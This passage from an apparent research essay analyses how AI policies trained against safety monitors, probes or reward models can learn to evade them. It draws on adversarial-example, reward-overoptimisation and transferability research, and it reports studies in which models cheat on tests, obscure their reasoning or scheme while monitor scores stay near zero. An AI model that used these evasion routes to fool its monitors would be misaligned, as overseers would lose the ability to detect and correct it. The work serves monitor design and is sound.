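Such estimates are much noisier than a true gradient. In the linear example, suppose the attacker draws a vector δ of 1,000 random numbers from a standard normal distribution and compares the scores at x + σδ and x − σδ, for some small σ. This yields the estimate (w·δ)δ. Its average is w, but its variance is (n + 1)‖w‖², so a single estimate is typically off by about 32 times the length of the gradient. Averaging 1,000 estimates reduces the error to about the length of the gradient, and reducing it to a tenth of that takes 100,000 estimates, whereas an attacker with the weights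 can compute the exact gradient in one calculation.

An attack can succeed with a poor estimate of the gradient. The images that Ilyas and colleagues attacked had 268,203 values each, so measuring the gradient once, one value at a time, would have taken more than 268,000 queries. Their whole attack took a median of 11,550 queries.

Subtracting a baseline, usually the average reward, from each reward makes the gradient estimate less noisy. Suppose a policy has two equally likely ways to do some harm. The monitor catches the first, which earns a reward of 9, and misses the second, which earns 10. Let θ be the log-odds of the second way, so that ∇log π is +0.5 for the missed behaviour and −0.5 for the caught one. A single sample then gives an estimate of either +5 or −4.5. The average, +0.25, is correct but tiny compared with the noise. If we first subtract the average reward of 9.5, both samples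 give exactly +0.25, and every update makes the missed behaviour more likely. In real cases some noise remains, but the average stays correct whenever the baseline doesn't depend on the sample. Chen and colleagues subtract an average in their image attack for the same reason.

A baseline can't help a policy learn behaviour that it never produces. If a policy produces a kind of evasion once in a million samples, a training run with 10,000 samples has a 1% chance of sampling it. A probe's gradient doesn't have this limit, because it can push activations towards a low score even if no sample has ever had one.

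Graded scores partly make up for not having the monitor's gradients. If the reward falls as the monitor's score rises, a variation that lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.90 earns slightly more reward, so training can approach the threshold in small steps. If the reward depends only on whether the alarm went off, both behaviours get the same penalty, and the policy learns nothing from the monitor until some harmful behaviour passes. Developers who must use a monitor in the reward could slow the search for such behaviour by using only the alarm, but the decision-only attacks suggest that this would not stop it.

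Nasr and colleagues used the same kind of reinforcement learning to attack text defences. They had a language model propose attacks and updated its weights based on how the attacks scored.

### Selecting runs and watching a deployed policy

A monitor reveals far less if it is used only to decide which training runs to keep. A decision to stop or continue a run carries at most one bit, and a choice among eight runs carries at most three. If each run has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a particular kind of evasion, choosing the one of the eight with the best monitor score raises that chance to at most eight in a million.

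Selection matters more when evasion is already fairly common. Suppose that out of 100 runs, 60 produce a well-behaved policy, 30 produce one whose misbehaviour the monitor flags and 10 produce one whose misbehaviour it misses. Discarding the flagged runs raises the share of policies with undetected misbehaviour from 10% to 14%. The developers are still better off, because the total share of policies that misbehave falls from 40% to 14%, but the monitor can't help them find the ones that remain.

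The information also accumulates if developers begin each round with the policy they chose in the last one. Over ten rounds with eight runs each, selection could in principle multiply the chance of a rare trait by up to 8¹⁰, or about a billion. In practice the increase would be far smaller, because the trait would have to develop in small steps and lower the monitor's score at each one.

Once developers deploy a policy with fixed weights, no gradient of the monitor's score reaches it. The policy can still reason from what it learned in training about what a monitor is likely to flag, and it may notice when the monitor blocks an action. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* warns against relying on the policy's ignorance of the monitor, because people have often fooled models that they couldn't query beforehand. The query counts for image attacks have little bearing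 on this case. Surrogate attacks are more relevant, and so is the success of people who attack language models by reasoning about them, although those people usually get many attempts. If the developers later train the policy on logs that include the monitor's verdicts, one of the earlier situations applies again.

### Why gradients are less useful on text

An attacker with full access to a text classifier can compute its gradient but can't simply follow it, because a token can only be replaced with another token. The gradient predicts the effect of very small changes, so it is a poor guide to the effect of a whole replacement, which may also change the sentence's meaning. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) attributes the ease of image attacks to the fact that pixels can change by tiny amounts.

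Researchers therefore use the gradient mainly to list promising replacements, which they then test. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) traces this approach from early attacks on text classifiers to Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an attack on language models. According to Nasr and colleagues, that attack takes 500 steps with 512 queries each to find a 20-token suffix. That is 256,000 queries, even for an attacker who has the weights, whereas the fast gradient sign method needs one calculation for an entire image.

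The results also tend to look strange. *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (2026) notes that Greedy Coordinate Gradient produces disfluent or nonsensical text, because nothing in the search rewards good grammar. A policy that wrote this way could hardly do its job, and a human reviewer would notice the text at once.

Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on language models still unreliable and recommend methods that work on the text directly. Against one defence that adds an optimised prompt, their reinforcement-learning attack succeeded 98% of the time and their gradient attack 96%, so access to the gradient gave no visible advantage.

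The difficulty of optimizing over discrete tokens gives a monitor little protection when the monitor is part of a policy's training. A probe's gradient passes through the policy's activations to its weights, and both can change by tiny amounts, so training against the probe doesn't require searching over tokens. Reinforcement learning uses tokens, but it samples them from the policy, which already writes fluently, and it needs only a score for the finished text.

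## Training a policy and a monitor against each other

A policy that trains against a fixed monitor can find the monitor's weaknesses, so an obvious remedy is to keep training the monitor too. Adversarial training in image research works similarly, and it is one of the few defences that have survived serious attempts to break them.

### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a single optimisation problem. Let θ be the classifier's weights, L its loss and S the perturbation set. The aim is to find

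min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where E is the average over images x with correct labels y. The inner loop is an attack, which looks for the permitted change that does the most damage to the current classifier. The outer loop then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images, which keep their original labels.

If the inner loop always found the worst change, and the outer loop brought the loss close to zero, no permitted attack would succeed. But a search can get stuck on a change far from the worst. Mądry and colleagues searched with projected gradient descent, which repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps and moves back into S whenever a step leaves it. They ran this search from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The searches ended at very different changes, but the resulting losses were almost equal, with no outliers.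 They conjectured that a classifier that resists this search will resist any other attack that relies on gradients.

Their best network for handwritten digits kept more than 89% accuracy under the strongest attacks they tried, and their CIFAR-10 network kept 46%. Against attacks made without access to the network, the two networks kept over 95% and 64%.

### What the robustness costs

Adversarial training takes much more computation than ordinary training. If the attack takes ten gradient steps, each update of the classifier requires about eleven gradient calculations instead of one. Mądry and colleagues also found that a network must be significantly larger to withstand strong attacks than to classify ordinary images.

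This training usually also lowers ordinary accuracy, and an example shows one reason. Suppose a monitor has one solid clue, such as whether a command deletes a log, which is right in 90% of cases. It also has 1,000 independent clues from writing style. Each averages +0.1 for harmful behaviour and −0.1 for harmless behaviour, with a standard deviation of 1. A single style clue is nearly useless, but the average of all 1,000 has a standard deviation of only about 0.03, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time.

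If an attacker can shift every style clue by 0.2 but can't change the solid one, the average for harmful behaviour moves from +0.1 to −0.1, and the monitor misses almost all of that behaviour. Adversarial training would teach the monitor to ignore style, which would leave it with 90% accuracy.

The protection also covers only perturbations in S. Gilmer and colleagues defeated Mądry and colleagues' own digit network by changing the background.

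### When the judge stays fixed

Language-model researchers have also measured what happens if only the policy trains. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied reward models, which learn to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Because human judgements are expensive, a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the humans and compared 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" models on 90% of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a policy against a fixed proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

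The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept going up. To describe the curve, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from where it started. With d as the square root of that divergence, the gold score follows

R(d) = d(α − βd)

when the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks the best one, and

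R(d) = d(α − β log d)

when reinforcement learning updates the policy. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The researchers chose the first formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence at the peak. Under the second, it peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value at about 7.4 times the divergence at the peak. A developer who watches only the proxy score sees steady improvement throughout.

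Random error in the proxy can't easily explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions with equal variance. Selecting for a high proxy score then partly selects for lucky noise, so each extra point of proxy score brings only half a point of gold score, but the gold score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues therefore concluded that either the noise is less well behaved than this model assumes or something else is going on. Similarly, random errors of this kind would make a monitor's low score less informative, but they wouldn't make further optimisation harmful.

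Larger proxies and more data delayed the problem. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) has since added the amount of preference data to the scaling law. It used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and its formula explains 97% to 99% of the variation. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though they warn that this could depend on their settings.

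Unlike the reward model's score, which was the whole objective, a monitor's score is normally a penalty alongside a reward for doing the task. The policy can avoid the penalty by behaving well, if doing so doesn't reduce its task reward too much.

### Fixed and updated probes

In September 2026, researchers from ETH Zurich and Tübingen tested whether updating the monitor makes good behaviour the easier option. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* used probe scores as the only signal for improving behaviour. A linear probe gives each token the score z(h) = w·h + b, where h is the policy's activation and a positive score means "harmful" or "dishonest". The policy's loss for that token is

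max(0, 1 + z(h)),

which reaches zero once the score is −1 or lower. A second term penalises the policy for changing its answers to ordinary requests. The gradient passes through the probe into the policy, as in a white-box attack.

For the harmfulness experiments, the researchers used Mistral 7B, which never had a tendency to refuse, and a version of Llama 3 8B with that tendency removed. They fitted the probes to 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers from a public dataset. For the dishonesty experiments, they used Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, and a dataset of honest and deceptive answers. At each step, the policy answered 16 prompts, the probe scored the answers, and the policy updated. The probe then either stayed frozen or trained for up to 2,000 steps on the updated policy's activations. The researchers ran 50 policy steps for harmfulness and 30 for dishonesty.

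They measured behaviour separately from the probe. A language model graded answers to 100 harmful requests on StrongREJECT, a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1. Another 100 prompts came from MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts its stated beliefs. Three standard benchmarks measured general ability.

With frozen probes, the loss fell to zero while the harmfulness score stayed above 0.40 for every model and type of probe. Harmful and harmless answers were still easy to tell apart in the activations, but the frozen probes' boundary no longer separated them. With updated probes, harmfulness fell substantially and general ability stayed close to its original level. The honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a linear probe, and to 0.75 with a group of linear probes that all had to be satisfied.

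The harmless answers were often strange. When asked how to make a bomb, one model gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of answers at the checkpoints the researchers selected, and a large share of the answers, especially from Mistral, was broken text. Training against a probe's score teaches the policy what to avoid but not what a good answer looks like. In the honesty runs, which didn't have this problem, the model typically challenged a false premise or admitted something it had previously concealed.

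The researchers also fitted new linear probes to the trained policies to test whether an auditor could still detect the property. The table gives the new probes' AUC.

| Policy and property | Text used for the test | Before training | After training against a linear probe | After training against a group of non-linear probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, harmfulness | Same dataset as the probe's training | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
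| Llama 3 8B, harmfulness | Same dataset as the probe's training | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-14B, dishonesty | Same dataset as the probe's training | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-14B, dishonesty | MASK | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.69 |

So probes could read the policies about as well as before, although on MASK, where the researchers measured the gain in honesty, the probes weren't very good to begin with. It is also hard to tell from an AUC of 0.85 to 0.90 how much a monitor would catch at a false alarm rate of 1%. In the first three rows the text came from datasets, so the test shows that the trained policy still represents harm or dishonesty in text it is given. It is weaker evidence about what the activations would look like if the policy itself misbehaved.

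The policies trained against frozen probes hadn't become much safer, yet new probes could detect harmfulness in them equally well. Being able to detect harmfulness in a policy therefore doesn't show that the policy behaves well, and a developer has to check both.

### How close this is to adversarial training

In both adversarial training on images and joint training of a policy and a probe, the classifier trains on what its current opponent produces. An image attack must leave the correct label unchanged, but a policy can lower its probe score either by evading the probe or by no longer doing harm. Updating the probe makes evasion less rewarding, because a shift in activations that fools the current probe is no longer rewarded once the probe has learned to detect it.

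The researchers also never trained the probes in this study on harmful answers that the probes had missed. Each time, they refitted the probes to the same labelled texts, as the changed policy represented them. The study had no counterpart to Mądry and colleagues' inner loop, which searches for the inputs that cause the worst errors, so its result gives no reason to think that the final probe would withstand a determined attack. The researchers make a similar point about their policies, which they tested with standard attacks but not adaptive ones.

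The training schedule also favoured the probes, which were updated up to 2,000 times for each policy update, and there were only 50 policy updates in total. In Go, both sides trained at length, and a new adversary could still beat the final defender. Nobody knows yet whether a long reinforcement-learning run on a much larger policy would turn out more like the probe experiment or more like Go.

### Identical scores, different behaviour

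Other recent studies are less encouraging. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) found that a 4-billion-parameter policy could learn to evade even highly accurate monitors.

Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on programming tasks. The policy earned its reward by passing one visible test, and they counted a program as cheating if it passed that test but failed a hidden one. A monitor estimated how early in its reasoning the policy had settled on its final answer, and settling early reduced the reward. They tested two versions of the monitor, with three training runs for each that differed only in random seed.

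All six runs ended with a median monitor score of zero, but their cheating rates differed widely. In three runs, the policy cheated on 9.4%, 13.3% and 15.6% of tasks. In the other three, it cheated on 88.3%, 93.0% and 93.8%, not far below the 98.4% in a run without a monitor. For one version of the monitor, the run with the most cheating had the lowest average score.

Zhou and Tao also trained three policies against a probe, and all three cheated on more than 95% of tasks. The probe had worked when it read the end of the program, but during training it read a different position, where its score was practically zero from the first step. It never gave the policies any useful signal, so this result isn't a second example of the effect described above. It does show why a monitor should be tested exactly where it will be used.

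Three runs per monitor are too few to estimate how often training goes wrong. The policy also faced almost no penalty for drifting from its starting point, and evasion is known to be common in that setting. But the runs do show that the same score can occur whether or not training goes wrong. Only the hidden tests distinguished the runs, much as the ETH Zurich and Tübingen researchers needed a separate judge to see that their frozen probes had failed.

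### Training for readable reasoning

Developers could also reward a policy for informative reasoning without telling it what any particular monitor thinks. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, worked out when such reasoning can help. Let X be the prompt, Z the written reasoning, O the output and Y whether the output misbehaves. The mutual information I(Y; Z | X) measures how much the reasoning reveals about misbehaviour beyond what the prompt already does. If δ is the most that reading the reasoning can add to a monitor's accuracy, then

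δ ≤ √(2 I(Y; Z | X)).

Reasoning that carries 0.005 nats of information about misbehaviour (a nat is the natural-logarithm unit of information) can therefore raise any monitor's accuracy by at most 10 percentage points.

Developers seldom have labels for Y, so Anwar and colleagues reward information about the whole output instead. The two quantities are related by

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | X, Y).

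This can fail because of the last term. Reasoning might reveal a program's variable names but nothing about whether the program cheats. Then I(O; Z | X) would be large and I(Y; Z | X) would be zero. Some information about the output is therefore necessary for monitoring but not sufficient.

The method samples several answers to the same prompt, each with its own reasoning. The reward for an output is the log of the ratio of its probability after its own reasoning to its average probability after all the sampled reasoning. For example, with 16 samples, if an output has probability 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.05 after each of the other 15, the average is about 0.097 and the reward is log(0.8/0.097), or about 2.1. If the output is equally probable after any of the sampled reasoning, the reward is zero.

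Anwar and colleagues tried this on programming, mathematics and translating theorems into a formal language, all with loopholes that a 7-billion-parameter policy could exploit. In two of the three tasks, the reasoning became misleading even though training did not reward a low monitor score. Rewarding a low score made the reasoning more misleading in all three. With the information reward added, cheating disappeared from programming, never appeared in mathematics and fell in theorem translation. A judge rated the reasoning as almost perfectly legible in every condition, including those where the monitor failed, so legible reasoning can still omit what a monitor needs to detect cheating.

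A policy could game this reward by copying its answer into its reasoning. When the researchers told a 120-billion-parameter policy that the grader rewarded predictable answers, the share of reasoning texts containing at least two copies of the answer rose from 3.8% to 55.1%. A judge found explicit attempts to game the reward in about 1% of cases, and the information score rose only slightly.

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) turned the reward into a separate training stage, with no task reward and no feedback from a monitor. This stage concentrates on the least informative reasoning. It also penalises the policy for changing which outputs follow from a given piece of reasoning, which discourages it from inventing a private code. The researchers applied this stage to policies whose reasoning they had deliberately made less informative, in two cases by teaching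 the policy to conceal misbehaviour. The last column multiplies the rate of misbehaviour by the monitor's miss rate.

| Source of the damage | Misbehaviour, before and after | Share caught, before and after | Undetected misbehaviour, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training against a monitor (programming) | 86.3%, then 26.6% | 1.4%, then 37.4% | About 85%, then 17% |
| Training on documents about monitors (customer support) | 55.6%, then 24.5% | 39.5%, then 93.1% | About 34%, then 2% |

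In the programming task, false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%, and most of the improvement came from less cheating rather than better detection. Training a third policy for brevity had made its reasoning less informative. The extra stage recovered 56% of the lost informativeness on one science benchmark while keeping 80% of the reduction in length, but it recovered only 24% on a mathematics test.

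The stage also helped undamaged policies. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, a probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on safe and unsafe answers) rose from 71.4% to 80.2%. The researchers haven't yet tested whether these gains survive later training, particularly training against a monitor. Many of the policies were also built to show the problem, so a policy that loses its readability in ordinary training might respond differently.

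### Training only the monitor

Developers can avoid much of this risk by hardening the monitor against test adversaries that they never deploy. This is much closer to adversarial training on images, where researchers discard the attacks and keep the classifier. The AI safety organisation Apollo Research describes such a plan in *All Monitoring Papers*. Automated attackers produce transcripts, the monitor trains on them, and eventually the attackers and the monitor train together. Apollo wants to run many different attackers in parallel, which should help avoid the narrow robustness that Tseng and colleagues saw in Go.

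Merkelbach and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Adversarial Training Makes Scheming Monitors Harder to Evade*, found that training a monitor against one attacker made it substantially harder for several others to deceive. Detection also improved modestly, and the gains extended to new domains. As in Go, a tougher test would be to train a new adversary against the finished monitor.

### Larger monitors and more time to think

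A bigger monitor usually helps. Mądry and colleagues needed larger networks to get any robustness, and in Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger reward models tracked the gold score through more optimization. The same experiments are somewhat reassuring about larger policies. A policy with 6 billion parameters exploited the proxy about as much as one with 1.2 billion, and its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence from the initial policy. But both policies were small and could barely reason, so this is weak evidence about a modern policy that can reason about how its grader works.

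More reasoning time seems to make a given attack fail more often without removing the weakness behind it. The Go programs lost less often when they searched more positions, but even very long searches didn't stop the cyclic attack.

Information theory gives one reason to expect limits on how much improving the monitor can help. Anwar and colleagues divide a monitor's error into wrongly predicting the policy's output from its reasoning and wrongly judging whether that output would be bad. A larger monitor, or one that reasons for longer, can reduce the second kind of error. But if training has removed the relevant facts from the reasoning, such a monitor can't recover them from that text. A monitor that also sees the policy's actions might be able to.

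### Should monitors ever be training signals?

The essay *when should we train against a scheming monitor* uses a simple model to set out the case against training a policy against its monitor. A "scheming" policy deliberately deceives its developers, and a strong schemer does so without the monitor noticing. In the earlier example of 100 training runs, suppose that 60 produce a well-behaved policy, 30 a schemer that the monitor catches and 10 a strong schemer. Developers who use the monitor only for detection can withdraw the 30 caught schemers, which leaves 70 policies, 14% of them strong schemers. If they instead train until the monitor no longer flags the policy, each caught schemer becomes either well-behaved or a strong schemer. When training favours neither outcome, the 30 split in the same ratio of 60 to 10. The chance of a well-behaved policy then rises from 60% to 86%, but the share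 of all runs that produce strong schemers also rises, from 10% to 14%.

For somebody who cares mostly about avoiding catastrophe, that is a bad trade-off, and on these assumptions the essay concludes that developers should almost never train against such monitors. It also says the main hope for such training is that it might generalise and favour real good behaviour. If training in the example multiplies the ratio of well-behaved policies to strong schemers by g, the chance of a strong schemer becomes 1/(1 + 6g), which is below the original 10% when g is greater than 1.5. But estimating g requires counting strong schemers, which the monitor doesn't detect.

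The ETH Zurich and Tübingen researchers present their results with updated probes as evidence against a blanket ban on training on interpretability tools. They associate that ban with the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who called such training "the most forbidden technique". They side with the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, who argues that the benefits and risks deserve more experiments. Their results with frozen probes do support part of Mowshowitz's worry, and nobody in this debate recommends optimizing hard against a frozen probe and then trusting its score.

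The remaining disagreement is largely about whether developers can keep an independent check. In the probe study, new probes still worked after training, and in the coding studies, hidden tests revealed the cheating. Both checks are harder where monitors matter most. There is usually no hidden test for whether a policy is deceiving its developers or deliberately doing poor work, and the labelled examples needed to fit a new probe may not resemble real cases. If developers then use the monitor in training, they can no longer rely on their best measurement, and they have no other good way to tell whether the policy has improved.

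## Whether what fools one model fools another

A policy that gets no feedback from its monitor could still evade it if behaviour that fools some other model also fools the monitor. Attackers of image classifiers often rely on transferability, the tendency of inputs that fool one model to fool another. They find inputs that fool a surrogate, a model they can examine, and send those inputs to the target. Transferability also matters to developers who run several monitors, because a second monitor adds little if it misses the same behaviour as the first.

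### What counts as transfer

*A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual measure of transfer, the fooling rate. If P adversarial examples fool the surrogate and Q of those also fool the target, the fooling rate is Q/P. In untargeted transfer, any wrong label from the target counts as a success. Targeted transfer is stricter because the target must give the wrong label the attacker chose.

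*Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) points out that for a classifier with only two labels, there is no difference between a targeted attack, which aims for a particular wrong label, and an untargeted attack, which aims for any wrong label. A basic monitor is such a classifier, so the only wrong label it can give a harmful transcript is "harmless".

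Wiyatno and colleagues classify transfer by how the surrogate and target differ. The two models may have different designs or training data, use different learning methods, or do different tasks, such as outlining objects in an image and detecting them.

### The first measurements

Szegedy and colleagues split 60,000 handwritten digits into two halves and trained three small networks. The first two had different designs but trained on the same half. The third had the same design as the first but trained on the other half. The table shows how often attacks designed for the first network also caused errors in the other two.

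| Network tested | Smallest change that fooled the first network (about 0.06) | The same change enlarged to 0.1 | Random noise of size 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different design, same training data | 26.2% | 98% | 2.8% |
| Same design, different training data | 5.9% | 43% | 2.7% |

The smallest changes transferred poorly, probably because they were only just large enough to change the first network's answer. Shared training data seems to have mattered more than shared design, although three networks are weak evidence. By analogy, behaviour that scores just below one monitor's threshold may well trigger another monitor, while behaviour that training has pushed far below the threshold is more likely to evade both.

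Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, found that attacks transfer between learning methods that work quite differently. Attacks built against logistic regression, a linear method, fooled a decision tree 87.42% of the time. A neural network was the hardest target. Attacks built against each method, including neural networks, fooled it between 0.82% and 38.27% of the time. Papernot and his colleagues also attacked classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google without knowing how either worked. They sent each classifier 800 queries, trained a logistic regression model to imitate its answers, and built attacks against the imitation. These attacks fooled Amazon's classifier 96.19% of the time and Google's 88.94%.

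*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) explains that an attacker who trains a surrogate on separate data relies partly on luck for the attack to fool the target. Training the surrogate on the target's answers lets the attacker improve the odds by imitating the target more accurately. A policy could imitate its monitor this way only if it saw many of the monitor's verdicts.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, moved from digits to ImageNet photographs and five well-known networks. They chose 100 images that all five labelled correctly, altered them to fool either one network or four at once, and tested the altered images on a network left out of the attack.

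| Networks attacked | Goal | Success on a network left out |
|---|---|---|
| One | Any wrong label | 61% to 95% |
| One | A chosen label | 0% to 4% |
| Four | Any wrong label | 94% to 100% |
| Four | A chosen label | 11% to 46% |

The changes were fairly large, averaging 17 to 31 brightness levels out of 255, and much smaller ones transferred badly. Three of the five networks were versions of one design, ResNet, but sharing a design made little difference. Attacks built against an unrelated network fooled the smallest ResNet 83% of the time, compared with 79% and 82% for attacks built against the other two ResNets. All five networks were trained on the same photographs.

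The attacks also worked on Clarifai, a commercial service whose training data and list of labels the researchers didn't know. The researchers attacked four networks to make images that would be given a chosen label. Clarifai gave irrelevant labels to 76% of these images, and 18% got something close to the chosen label. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) reports that images made to fool four undefended networks also fooled eight defended ones 82% of the time on average, although the attacks took no account of the defences.

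A basic monitor has only two answers, so the high untargeted rates are the relevant comparison. A monitor that sorts behaviour into twenty kinds of harm and one harmless class might be harder to evade by transfer, because an attack that changes its answer without controlling what it changes to would often move it from one kind of harm to another. The low targeted rates suggest this, but they come from networks with 1,000 labels.

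### Why separate models share weaknesses

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* attributes transfer to the same linearity that makes gradient attacks effective. If two models learn similar weights, a change to the input that aligns with one model's weights also aligns with the other's. Goodfellow illustrates this with two linear classifiers that learned similar weights after being trained on different sets of images to tell 3s from 7s.

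This explanation doesn't fit larger networks well. Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of their five ImageNet networks were almost perpendicular to one another. However, when they plotted the region around one photograph that each network labeled correctly, the five regions had nearly the same boundaries.

*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) measured how close different models' decision boundaries are. On handwritten digits, an attack had to move an image by 1.64 on average to fool one network, and a second network's boundary was only 0.32 from the first's in the same direction. Giving the second network an early form of adversarial training increased the gap to 0.63. The paper's attacks moved images by 5, more than enough to cross both boundaries.

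They also counted the independent ways of fooling a network. Suppose a change of fixed length causes an error if the cosine of its angle with the gradient is at least α. The squared cosines of k mutually perpendicular changes add up to at most 1, so kα² ≤ 1 and k is at most 1/α². If α = 0.15, for example, k is at most 44. For one pair of simple networks, an average of 44 perpendicular changes fooled the first network, and about 25 of those also fooled the second. Random mixtures of the changes fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. For a pair of convolutional networks, only about 2 of 15 changes transferred.

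The "pockets" Szegedy and colleagues described are therefore large regions, at least for images of digits. *PubDef* (2023) later found some evidence of similar regions in a few CIFAR-10 images when the attacks were built on robustly trained networks.

None of this explains why separately trained models put their boundaries in similar places. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace it to the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. For labels y of +1 or −1, a feature is useful if

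E[y · f(x)] > 0,

which means that it tends to point to the right label. It is robust if it remains useful after the worst permitted change:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0.

A feature can be useful without being robust. For instance, a faint texture might be more common in photographs of cats but easy to add to a photograph of a dog. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so models learn both robust and fragile features. Two models trained on similar data tend to learn the same fragile features, so an attack that reverses them fools both models.

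Their main experiment tested whether fragile features are enough to classify real images. They altered each training image slightly so that an ordinary network misclassified it, then used the network's wrong answer as the image's new label. A picture that anyone would call a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network only on these apparently mislabelled images and tested it on unaltered images with their true labels.

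| Training images | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on a restricted version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images with true labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, wrong labels picked at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, one fixed wrong label per class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would get 10% of CIFAR-10 images right. The last row is the most striking, because a network that had learned from the visible content would label every dog a cat and do worse than guessing. The network in that row must have learned from the tiny changes, and what it learned from them also holds in ordinary images.

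Ilyas and colleagues then trained five network designs on mislabelled images made with a single network. As the explanation predicts, the designs that learned the most from these images were also fooled most often by attacks made with that network.

The explanation doesn't cover every case. The paper cites Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that don't transfer and can't train a network to classify real images. It also cites Gabriel Goh, who found that robust features account for a little of the accuracy in the random-label version.

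Monitors learn from labelled transcripts, which may contain similarly fragile clues. If the harmful examples in a widely used dataset tend to be more formal than the harmless ones, every monitor trained on it may learn to rely on tone, whichever company builds it.

An attacker may not need a surrogate. In the 2017 study, Tramèr and colleagues shifted images of 3s toward the average 7, and images of 7s toward the average 3, without consulting any model. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear classifier, from 99.3% to 43% for a simple neural network and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional one. In malware detection, shifting fewer than 10 of 1,000 features reduced accuracy from above 94% to 65% for a linear detector and 72% for a neural network. A policy with information about how harmful and harmless behaviour usually differ could use a similar method without any information about its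 monitor, provided the harm doesn't depend on the features it changes.

Attacks don't always transfer between models. Tramèr and colleagues changed two central pixels of each digit so that they had opposite signs in 3s and the same sign in 7s. A linear classifier can't use this pattern, because neither pixel is informative alone, but a quadratic classifier can multiply the two and rely on the result. Attacks had transferred between the two classifiers more than 60% of the time, but they stopped transferring after this change. Each classifier was still vulnerable to its own attack, and combining the two attacks fooled both.

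### Attacks on inputs and attacks on activations

Two studies in 2024 found that transfer also fails for some language models that accept images. An altered image can make the model it was optimised against comply with harmful requests, but these images rarely worked on other models, even when researchers had optimised them against eight models at once.

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, argue that whether an attack transfers between models depends on where it acts. An attack in data space changes the input, which every model receives in the same form. An attack in representation space changes the activations inside one model, and another model may encode the same information in quite different numbers. In the models they studied, a separately trained component converts each image into activations for the language model, so altering an image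 is more like an attack in representation space.

The proof that changes to inputs and changes to activations transfer differently uses two models that compute exactly the same function. The first is f(x) = w · φ(x), where φ(x) stands for its activations and w for its final weights. The second rotates the activations and compensates in its weights, so any change to x affects both models' outputs equally. But adding δ to the activations changes the first model's output by w · δ and the second's by w · Qδ, where Q is a rotation.

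If the rotation is random, the strongest attack on the first model is as likely to push the second model's output away from the attacker's goal as toward it. The average size of its effect on the second model is about √(2/(πH)) times its effect on the first, where H is the number of activations. With 4,096 activations, that is about 1.2%.

Gupta and colleagues then tested real models. Ten image classifiers that differed only in their random seed were vulnerable to the same attacks on pixels, but attacks on their inner layers mostly failed to transfer. Attacks on the internal representations of language models also failed to transfer between independently developed models. These attacks did transfer consistently among 13 versions of one Llama model, which the researchers had made by training the model further on different data.

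The average cosine similarity between the activations of any two of these versions was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independent models. A second similarity measure reached 0.99 even for some independent pairs. Gupta and colleagues describe both measures as heuristic.

Training a policy against a probe resembles an attack in representation space. The shift in activations doesn't affect a monitor that reads only text if the text stays the same. If the policy instead learns to change its wording or actions, the change reaches every monitor that reads them and may fool several. Combining a probe with a text monitor therefore protects better against evasion through activations than combining two probes on the same policy.

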